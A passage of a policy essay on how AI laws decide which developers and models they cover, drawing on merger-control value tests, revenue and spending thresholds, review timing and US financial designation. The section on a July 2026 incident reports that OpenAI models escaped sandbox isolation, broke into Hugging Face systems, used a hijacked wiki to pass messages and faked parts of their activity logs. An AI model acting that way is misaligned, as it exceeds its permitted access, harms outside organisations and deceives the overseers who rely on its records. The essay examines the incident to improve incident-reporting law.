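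Valuation is harder when the buyer does not pay in cash. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, accepts any method that valuers recognise in practice. Most methods discount the target's expected earnings or cash flow. If a start-up has no reliable forecasts, a valuer can apply the ratio of price to sales, or to some other figure, from similar companies. Two competent valuers could easily disagree about whether a deal is worth more than €400 million.

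When a buyer pays in shares, the deal's value can change before closing. Facebook paid for WhatsApp mostly in its own shares, and their price rose, bringing the deal's value to about $22 billion when it closed. A statute should therefore set the date for valuing the shares. Under India's rules, a deal may count as above the threshold if the buyer cannot establish its value with reasonable certainty.

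### The trouble with local activity

A deal can be worth billions without affecting the country whose authority wants to review it, so all three countries also require the target company to be active within their borders. In Germany, this requirement has caused more litigation than the price has.

The main case concerned Kustomer, a customer-service platform that Meta bought in 2022. The Bundeskartellamt ordered the parties to notify the deal, then cleared it after a short review. Meta challenged the bill for the procedure, arguing that the authority had no jurisdiction. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf agreed, holding that handling German consumers' data for business clients abroad did not by itself make Kustomer active enough in Germany.

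The Federal Court of Justice overturned that judgment in June 2025. According to CMS's *German federal court confirms FCO's interpretation of transaction value thresholds*, the court held that handling German consumers' data can be enough, at least when Kustomer does so for clients in Germany, but left open whether the same applies to clients abroad. Activity is "significant" unless its effect on the market is negligible. The number of consumers affected may count towards this, but turnover may not.

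That is a broad test, and firms still cannot apply it with confidence. In two cases about Adobe's acquisitions, the Düsseldorf court had compared the target's German users with all its potential users in Germany, and implied that about 1 per cent might be enough. The Bundeskartellamt appealed. Rosenfeld and Steinbarth (2026) say in *Merger Control 2026* that it remains especially unclear how to measure activity when a case does not involve data processing.

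India instead set a numerical threshold, which a digital service meets if at least 10 per cent of its users worldwide are in India. The buyer can check this quickly, but the results can be odd. An app with 200,000 Indian users out of 2 million meets the threshold, while one with 90 million out of a billion does not meet it on this measure. The share of the country's potential users who use the service, as in the Adobe cases, would be a better guide to local importance, though somebody would have to estimate the number of potential users.

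### What the value tests brought in

PYMNTS's *The Transaction Value Threshold in Germany* reports that the German test produced eight extra notifications in 2017 and ten in 2018, some of them precautionary. Critics had expected a huge number from around the world. Notifications under the test have since risen to about 30 a year, out of roughly 875 merger notifications, according to a German federal government bill, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026).

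Few of these filings led to further investigation. Hogan Lovells' *No value in the future?* (March 2025) describes an in-depth review of a biotech deal as the first to result from the test. It also says that many businesses notified deals because they were unsure whether the test applied.

The filings have led to only one in-depth review in more than seven years, but a filing costs little compared with the deal. The German federal government estimates that an ordinary notification costs a company about €18,700, made up of 60 hours of staff time at €62.40 an hour and €15,000 in legal advice. That is less than 0.005 per cent of a €400 million deal. Uncertainty and delay probably cost the parties more. The test may also have deterred some harmful deals, which would not appear in the filings.

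The bill would reduce the burden further with an optional short form, which should take 20 hours and cost €5,000 in legal advice. If the Bundeskartellamt did not demand a full notification within two weeks, the parties could go ahead. The government expects about 32 value-based cases a year, of which two would need the full procedure.

The bill would also extend the test to targets that are likely to become active in Germany, usually within two years. The government lists Microsoft's deals with the AI developers OpenAI and Inflection among those that the Bundeskartellamt could not review. It blames the local-activity condition, which considers only what the target is already doing in Germany. The deal value was not the obstacle. The change would close this gap but require firms to forecast a target's activity in Germany, and CMS's *12th Amendment to the German Act against Restraints of Competition*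 raises the question of when expected activity is concrete enough to count. The reform was still only planned in mid-October 2026, when experts disagreed about it at a parliamentary hearing, as Jeglinski (2026) reports in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*.

### Revenue: California's test for large developers

A deal-value test applies only to acquisitions, so it can't identify a developer that builds its own models. AI laws have instead used other financial measures, such as revenue and development spending.

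California's SB 53 classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 matches California's definitions, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

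The revenue test is easy to apply and protects small firms from costs they could not afford. Because it includes affiliates, a laboratory cannot avoid the test by leaving all the sales to its parent company. However, revenue measures ability to pay and is a poor guide to danger. All the group's sales count, including those from groceries or advertising, so a rich firm with a mediocre model can be "large" while a start-up with a far better one is not. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell.

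A revenue test can also take effect late. A developer may train a model in one year, release it the next and only then earn enough to qualify, and the heavier duties would begin the year after that. This delay is a serious weakness in a law concerned with what happens inside a laboratory before release.

### Training cost: the $100 million floor

California's vetoed SB 1047 combined its threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate this cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million minimum too, but Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments replaced it with California's language.

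Because a model had to meet both conditions, the floor could only exempt models. Its effect is easiest to see as a single compute threshold:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and ($100 million × FLOP per dollar)

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP and $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25. The compute condition is then the stricter one, and the floor has no effect. If the rental price halves, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, which becomes the effective threshold and doubles each time the price halves again.

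The drafters wanted this effect, but the threshold would rise when it should fall to account for better algorithms. The cost floor would also undo most of the proposed reduction to 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, $100 million paid for 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, so a law with both conditions would exempt models trained with between 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A cost test also needs a rule about which costs count. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. The figure excluded staff costs and earlier research and experiments. It would be a reasonable figure to use for SB 1047's cost test, but it is a poor guide to what a rival would have to spend to build such a model from nothing.

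### Research spending: regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes using the developer's total spending instead. Entity-based regulation applies to a company based on the company's characteristics, and its duties can cover everything the company does. The paper's sample text would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

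Their case for a trigger based on company spending begins with OpenAI's o1, which came out shortly before the veto of SB 1047 and improved partly by using more computation while answering questions. OpenAI also released the smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A spending trigger would not depend on which method produced the latest gains.

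Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Two models that are fairly safe alone might be dangerous together, for instance if a capable agent could use a weaker model's knowledge of biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one medicine at a time because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

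An entity-based law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, so a duty to report each new one leads to arguments about which changes qualify. A company covered because of its spending could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

The most obvious objection to a spending threshold is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies, although courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that a high threshold would miss firms well behind the frontier, which could help somebody build a biological weapon if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading firms would still need their own rules.

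The paper gives too little attention to two practical problems. The first is which spending counts toward the $1 billion. The sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models with broad, human-like abilities, and a company could argue about which of its projects have that aim. The second is how computing is accounted for. A developer that rents $1.2 billion of computing for research each year exceeds the threshold on that item alone, while one that buys $3 billion of chips and writes them off over five years may record only $600 million a year. A law should specify which accounting method applies, or count all research computing at its rental price.

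The other problem is that thresholds set in money go out of date. The German bill would raise the worldwide turnover threshold for mergers by half, to €750 million, partly because prices and sales have grown. Spending on AI is growing much faster, so a $1 billion threshold may not single out the leading developers for long. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, and they are probably right, because better algorithms do not make it obsolete in the same way.

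### Three developers and three tests

The three developers below are invented. Harbour is a retail group with a weak chatbot. Kestrel is a start-up with no sales and an excellent model, trained with unusually efficient methods. Lantern is a state-backed laboratory that gives away its model's weights, the trained values needed to run it. Its model is nearly as good as Kestrel's.

| Test | Harbour | Kestrel | Lantern |
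|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | $40 billion: caught | none: missed | $30 million: missed |
| Training cost above $100 million | $160 million: caught | $60 million: missed | $180 million: caught |
| Research spending above $1 billion | $400 million: missed | $1.4 billion: caught | $700 million: missed |

A revenue threshold would cover only Harbour, which has the weakest model. A training-cost threshold would also cover Lantern, but would miss Kestrel because it trains its models efficiently. A research-spending threshold would cover Kestrel and exclude Harbour, but would miss Lantern.

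California's law combines revenue with compute, but this does not help here. At the $2 rental price, Harbour's training run took about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, Lantern's 1.3 × 10^26 and Kestrel's 4.3 × 10^25. Harbour would therefore be a large frontier developer with the full set of duties, Lantern would be a frontier developer with lighter duties, and Kestrel would have no duties.

Lantern's result depends on how the law treats subsidies. Suppose the state also gives Lantern free use of a computing centre for research, worth $500 million a year at market prices. If the law counts this, Lantern's research spending is $1.2 billion, and the spending test then covers Kestrel and Lantern but not Harbour. SB 1047 would have dealt with the same problem for training costs by using market prices, whatever the developer had actually paid.

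A rule that counts the subsidy is harder to enforce than to write, because a foreign state-backed laboratory may publish no accounts and the reviewing authority can't send auditors abroad. Training cost is the easiest of the three amounts to estimate from outside when a developer publishes its model's weights and the amount of training text. An analyst can then estimate the compute used in pre-training and multiply it by a market price.

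## Choosing the event that starts a review and the time allowed

Compute thresholds and money tests determine which models or developers a law covers. The law must also set when a duty begins and how long the authority has to finish its review. A duty that begins at public release comes too late for harm a model does during the developer's testing, but if the duty begins when training is planned, there is no model to examine yet.

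### The events in a model's life

| Event | What an authority could examine | Laws and proposals that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | The compute budget and security plans | EU AI Act, for notice to the Commission; US Executive Order 14110 (revoked); SB 1047 (vetoed) |
| End of training | A complete model that no outsider has used | EU AI Act, for the same notice, if the developer learns only then that it crossed the threshold |
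| Internal use | The model and what staff do with it | California's SB 53, through recurring reports to the state |
| Release to partners | The model, its safeguards and the contracts | SB 53, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model |
| Public release | The finished product | EU AI Act, for most duties; SB 53, for a transparency report; the June 2026 US order, for government access beforehand |
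| Later modification | The change and new test results | SB 53, if the change is substantial; EU AI Act, if another firm's change takes over a third of the original compute |
| Incident | What went wrong | EU AI Act; the California, New York and Illinois laws |

The European duties begin at two times. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it, and it may learn this before training starts. But the duties to evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only when the developer places it on the EU market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), traces this gap to the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission could therefore know about a powerful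 model for months before the main duties apply.

Illinois lists development among its triggers, but Huxiu notes that the core disclosure duties in the American state laws still follow deployment. According to the law firm O'Melveny, California covers the period before deployment by requiring large frontier developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Lawmakers took these reports out of the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

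Public release is the easiest event to prove and date. The end of training is much harder to date because developers keep adjusting a model. The start of internal use is also hard to date because it can be one engineer trying an early version. A drafter who wants an early trigger could choose an event that leaves a record, such as the first time the developer gives the model access to company systems.

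A released model can also become more capable without any of these events, for instance when users let it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing compute thresholds impose no duties based on the computation a model uses while answering. According to Ansari, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation while answering.

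Reports at fixed intervals would pick up such changes. The evaluation organisation METR has also argued for them, on the grounds that a deadline tied to release encourages developers to rush their assessments just before it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

### The Hugging Face incident and California's law

During internal cybersecurity testing in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

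OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but California's officials don't think SB 53 required it to tell the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Commentators have blamed the compute threshold, an exemption for internal testing or the definition of a reportable incident, and the definition is the best explanation.

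SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois use the same definition:

| Reportable incident | Did the July incident qualify? |
|---|---|
| Somebody tampers with or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results | No, because there were no injuries |
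| A catastrophic risk materialises, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met every condition for deception. The models may have hidden what they were doing, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. In late August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to show. A material increase in catastrophic risk is still harder to show because the damage was small, although OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" would support the case for it.

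Internal testing probably did not exempt OpenAI. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack within a controlled environment and had not, as far as they know, planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better than KQED's. A model also does not have to be on sale to count as a frontier model.

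The compute threshold may also have been an obstacle. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold, and if neither OpenAI model reached it, SB 53 would not treat either as a frontier model. In its account, OpenAI gives no compute figure and says only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A lower threshold alone would not have been enough, because the incident would still have had to fit one of the four categories.

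The reporting deadline makes the definition harder to apply. A developer must normally report within 15 days of discovery. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, so the period would have ended on 4 August, three weeks before it published its technical findings. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that a report is supposed to reveal.

The date of discovery is also open to argument. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. If a law counted that as discovery of the escape, the 15 days would have run out by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A drafter should say whether the 15 days start when any employee sees the relevant facts or when somebody senior understands their importance, though the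 second option rewards poor internal communication.

### The same incident under the EU AI Act

Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the July incident to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Whether a serious incident must be reported depends on which model was involved. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duty to report begins once a developer places a model on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, its part in the break-in would support a duty to report, but the research model's part alone would not. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, stresses that Article 2(8) of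 the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On that view, an unreleased model acting alone could do the same damage in a similar break-in without anyone having to report it.

The exclusion may be narrower for models that staff already use in their daily work. Ansari cites research by Matteo Pistillo, who concludes that the Act covers internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions. An unreleased model that writes a company's software is arguably in use, whereas the models in July were being tested. Use will be hard to distinguish from testing in a laboratory that uses its newest model to build and test the next one.

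The harm must also be serious enough to meet the Act's definition, which, according to DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes some data might not qualify. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report cybersecurity breaches, but the rules for other incidents are less clear. When OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages, they stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so The Next Web could find no obvious deadline, although OpenAI did file a report. OpenAI filed no formal report of another incident, known as RubyGems, and according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), the law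 is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October, it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener wanted changed

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to be required to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports an expert's view that the request could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

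These changes would bring the law's duties forward to training. But unless the Legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect the next break-in immediately through monitoring and still have no duty to report it to the state.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, argued that the state should have kept the earlier one, SB 1047, and told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, without proof of deception. However, it would still have required proof of the increased risk, and its compute and cost thresholds might have excluded the models.

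Arnold and Llerena suggest making more incidents reportable, including unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if they do no harm. The developer could send a short notice first and a full account after containing the problem. One workable trigger would be a developer's model gaining unauthorised access to any computer system outside the company. Engineers could confirm this within days, without judging the model's intentions or estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

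### How long a review may take

Merger control and investment screening usually give the authority a short first period to clear simple cases and a longer one for difficult cases. The table compares these periods with the roughly 60 days between the releases of two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra was out by September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The table also converts working days to calendar days, counting seven calendar days for every five working days and ignoring holidays.

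| Regime or proposal | Basic period | Share of a 60-day gap | If the authority looks further |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | 25 working days (35 days) | 58% | 90 more working days, for about 161 days in all |
| US merger control | 30 days | 50% | Usually 30 more days after the parties supply extra documents, which can take months |
| UK investment screening | 30 working days (42 days) | 70% | 30 more working days, extendable by 45, for about 147 days in all |
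| US investment screening | 45 days | 75% | 45 more days, then 15 for the President, for 105 days in all |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | up to 30 days | up to 50% | – |
| Senate AI Safety Board bill | 45 days | 75% | – |
| Proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 60 to 90 days | 100–150% | – |

A merger may last for decades, so a 35-day wait hardly affects its value. The same wait takes up more than half the time an AI model spends as its developer's newest product. A full EU merger review would take more than twice as long as a model stays the newest.

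These percentages overstate the loss if the developer can start the next stage of work during a review. Under a 30-day standstill on every release, all models would come out 30 days late, so each would still be the newest for 60 days. If the developer had to finish one review before starting the next stage of work, the gap between releases would grow to 90 days and the number of releases would fall from about six a year to four. Customers also keep using older models. For a model that earns money for a year, 30 days is 8 per cent of its commercial life and 90 days is 25 per cent.

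A call-in power can delay some developers and not others. If an authority reviews one developer's model for 30 days and does not review a rival's, the first developer falls half a product cycle behind. A short compulsory wait for every model above a threshold may therefore harm competition less than a longer wait for only a few.

The period also determines how many reviews the authority must run at once. If five laboratories each made six releases a year and each review took 60 days, about five reviews would be open at a time on average (30 × 60 / 365). Releases tend to come in clusters, so the authority would need enough staff for more than five.

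An earlier trigger can shorten the wait. If a review takes R days and starts T days before the planned release, then

delay to release = the larger of 0 and (R − T)

A 60-day review that starts 45 days before the planned release delays the release by only 15 days. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, so even a 90-day review could have ended before the launch. Shorter product cycles leave less time for a review before release. The authority would also be testing a model that was still changing, so the developer would have to report important changes and the authority would have to repeat some tests.

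The law should also specify when the review period begins and what happens if the authority misses the deadline. In EU merger control, the period begins only after the parties submit a complete notification, and discussions beforehand can last for months. If the Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. Applying that rule to AI would protect developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed authority could approve a dangerous model by default.

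### What an authority can undo after release

An authority can safely do more of its review after release if it can still reverse the release. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can switch off access. In June 2026, as Lawfare recounts, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

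Withdrawal disrupts businesses that have built products on the model, and it cannot reverse harm that users have already done with it. But it stops further use through the developer's service.

A developer cannot recall published weights once people have copied them to their own computers, even if ordered to, and users can train away many of the model's built-in safeguards. Wiener told Mission Local that "countless" open models were already free to download, many of them from overseas.

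A completed merger is harder to undo than the release of a hosted model but easier to undo than the publication of weights. Authorities can order a company to sell what it bought, but by then staff may have left and the businesses may have combined their systems. Meta bought Giphy, a library of animated images, for a reported $400 million in 2020 and sold it for $53 million in 2023 after Britain's competition authority ordered the sale.

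A simple comparison shows when reviewing before release is worth the delay. Let p be the chance that a review would find a reason to stop the model, H the harm from releasing it anyway, s the share of that harm that a later withdrawal would prevent, and D the cost of waiting. Reviewing before release is better if

p × (1 − s) × H > D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 2 per cent, H is $5 billion and D is $40 million. For a hosted model, withdrawal might prevent 80 per cent of the harm. Reviewing before release then saves an expected $20 million more than reviewing afterwards, which is less than D, so the delay is not justified. For published weights, withdrawal prevents almost none of the harm, so the saving is about $100 million and the delay is worthwhile. If the possible harm were $50 billion, the saving for the hosted model would rise to $200 million, and its release should wait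 too.

A law could therefore let a developer offer a model through its own servers after a short check, but bar it from publishing the weights until a longer review ends. The developer would start earning revenue sooner, and the authority could study how people use the model before deciding about the weights. The authority would need the legal power to order a withdrawal at short notice, and the developer would need to keep the technical means to carry it out. Models capable of catastrophic harm within days of release would still need a full review before any release.

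## Designating individual firms or models by name

A developer can check for itself whether it has crossed a threshold for computation, revenue or spending. Under designation, an authority decides that a named firm or model belongs in the regime. American financial regulators have had the power to designate firms since 2010, and in using it they have lost a lawsuit and changed policy several times. They also apply size thresholds to banks, so the two approaches can be compared.

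### How American regulators designate a non-bank

In September 2008 the US government rescued American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of other firms' debt. AIG was not a bank and did not have to follow the rules for banks. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a non-bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

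The council adopted its first procedure in 2012. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014), an audit for Congress, describes the steps:

1. The council screened non-banks by numbers, though it could also pick a firm that the numbers missed.
2. Staff studied some of the remaining firms, mainly using public information and data that other regulators already held.
3. The council told a firm that it was under consideration, asked it for data and studied it in depth. The firm could submit evidence against designation.
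4. Once the evidence was complete, the council had 180 days to vote on a proposed designation. Approval took two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary.
5. The firm had 30 days to request a private hearing.
6. The council voted again, with the same majority, on a final designation.
7. The firm could ask a federal court to cancel the decision, and the council had to reassess each designation every year.

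A firm passed the screen if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met any one of five other thresholds. One of these, according to the U.S. Treasury, was $30 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the firm fails to repay its debts.

Fewer than 50 firms passed the first screen in June 2012. By September 2014 the council had begun studying 14 of them. It had designated three, proposed designating a fourth and dropped five. These few decisions took a lot of work. The Federal Reserve alone had about 25 people working on the evaluations in 2014, most of them part-time.

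The council abolished the numerical screen in 2019 and merged the steps into a two-stage review, which is still the procedure according to CustomsMobile's copy of the guidance. Before that, a non-bank with $40 billion in assets could be fairly confident that the council would leave it alone, but it can no longer get that assurance from a published figure.

### Four designations and how they ended

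| Firm | Designated | Ended | Lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | 4 years 2 months | The council rescinded it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | 2 years 11 months | The council rescinded it |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | 5 years 1 month | The council rescinded it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | 1 year 3 months | A court cancelled it |

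AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, accepted their designations, as Treasury & Risk's *AIG and GE Capital Are Systemically Important* (2013) reported. The insurers Prudential and MetLife contested theirs.

GE Capital is the strongest example in favor of designation. It cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term borrowing, and the council then removed its designation. In the U.S. Treasury announcement, Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process". However, General Electric's investors had also wanted a smaller finance arm, so designation doesn't fully explain the changes.

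AIG had shrunk too, but the council split six to three on releasing it from designation, with one member recused (Turner, 2017, *FSOC rescinds AIG's SIFI designation*). President Obama had appointed all three members who voted against.

Prudential's release is the hardest to explain by changes at the firm, because it had more assets in 2018 than when the council designated it. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that a detailed analysis had found no significant risk that the company could threaten financial stability (National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation*). That may be right, since size is only one of the factors in the law. But the council had reached the opposite conclusion five years earlier, when Prudential was a similar company.

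### Why MetLife won

The Financial Stability Oversight Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. Over the next 14 months, council staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council designated MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one. MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

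Collyer objected mainly that the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The 2012 guidance listed six factors and said that three of them, including a firm's leverage (its borrowing relative to its capital), would help assess how vulnerable the firm was to distress. In MetLife's case the council assumed distress and considered only its consequences. An agency may change its interpretation of a law, but it has to acknowledge the change and give reasons, and the council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed.

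The council had also promised in its guidance to treat a firm as a threat only if its distress could do significant damage to the wider economy. It added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife but did not estimate how much they would lose. For example, it noted that the holders of $30.6 billion of MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses". It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, assets that would protect some creditors if MetLife failed to pay.

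Finally, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that it was unreasonable to weigh the benefits of a decision while ignoring its costs.

A more careful council could have avoided much of this by following its guidance or openly revising it. It could also have used the other legal ground for designation, the nature and scale of a firm's activities. A month before the final vote, GAO had criticised the council for using only the financial-distress ground. Collyer later observed that the council's reasoning about MetLife's links to other firms would have suited the activities ground.

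The cost ruling is harder for a drafter to address. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that a designated insurer would have to meet, so nobody could have accurately estimated the cost of meeting them. No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration. An AI law can reduce the problem by setting out the duties before anyone is designated and stating whether the authority must weigh their cost.

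### Guidance that changes with the government

The council has rewritten its approach twice since 2012 and proposed a third rewrite in March 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) observes that the revisions have followed changes of administration.

| Guidance | Tries to regulate risky activities before naming firms | Weighs costs against benefits | Assesses how likely the firm is to get into distress |
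|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | No | Yes, as the court read it |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No | No |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The proposal would also give a firm and its regulators time to fix a problem before an in-depth review, expected to be 180 days. According to the Federal Register (2026), the council would have to find a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, a higher bar than in 2023. In July, the council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). An account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance.

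Regulators have good reasons to start with activities rather than individual firms. In March 2020 investors pulled money out of many money market funds at once, and designating any one fund would have done little to help. Designation can also distort competition, because undesignated rivals can offer the same products without the extra costs. Both points apply to AI. If every laboratory isolates its models poorly during testing, a rule for all of them is better than designating one.

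However, a council that must try everything else first may never designate anyone. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has designated no non-bank since MetLife. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial agencies, found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation. Other committees kept monitoring risks, and member agencies told the auditors that the council could still do its job. The power went unused under both the 2019 and 2023 guidance, so strict guidance can't be the only reason.

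Some members would abolish the power. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called non-bank designation "ill-advised and flawed from the start", according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

In 2012 the same council designated eight clearing and payment firms under another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, and those designations have lasted far longer than the insurers' did. Most of these firms already had a federal regulator and expected close supervision. The insurers were regulated mainly by states, so designation gave them a new federal supervisor and costs that most of their competitors did not have. A frontier AI developer would be closer to the insurers' position.

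A drafter who wants designations to survive a change of government can make the criteria harder to alter. In 2019 the council committed to consulting the public before changing its guidance on non-banks. In 2023 it put its method for analysing risks in a separate document, which it could depart from more freely. The 2026 proposal would move the method back into the guidance, so a later council would have to consult before changing it. A consultation requirement protects firms from sudden changes, but it would also slow an authority's response to a new kind of AI risk.

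### Size thresholds for banks and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act automatically applied stricter standards to any bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. This covered about 30 American companies and American operations of foreign banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*. Regulators didn't have to prove that a particular bank was dangerous, so there was no such finding for a bank to challenge in court, as MetLife had. But a regional lender with $60 billion in assets fell under the same regime as JPMorgan Chase, which was more than thirty times its size.

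In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it judged them appropriate to protect financial stability or the bank's soundness. The law combined a fixed threshold with discretion to go below it, as the EU AI Act does for models.

Silicon Valley Bank needed a systemic rescue even though it was below the automatic threshold for systemic importance. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it in the discretionary range. The bank had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and insurance did not cover most of its deposits. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day. The federal government then used an exception for systemic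 risk to protect all its depositors.

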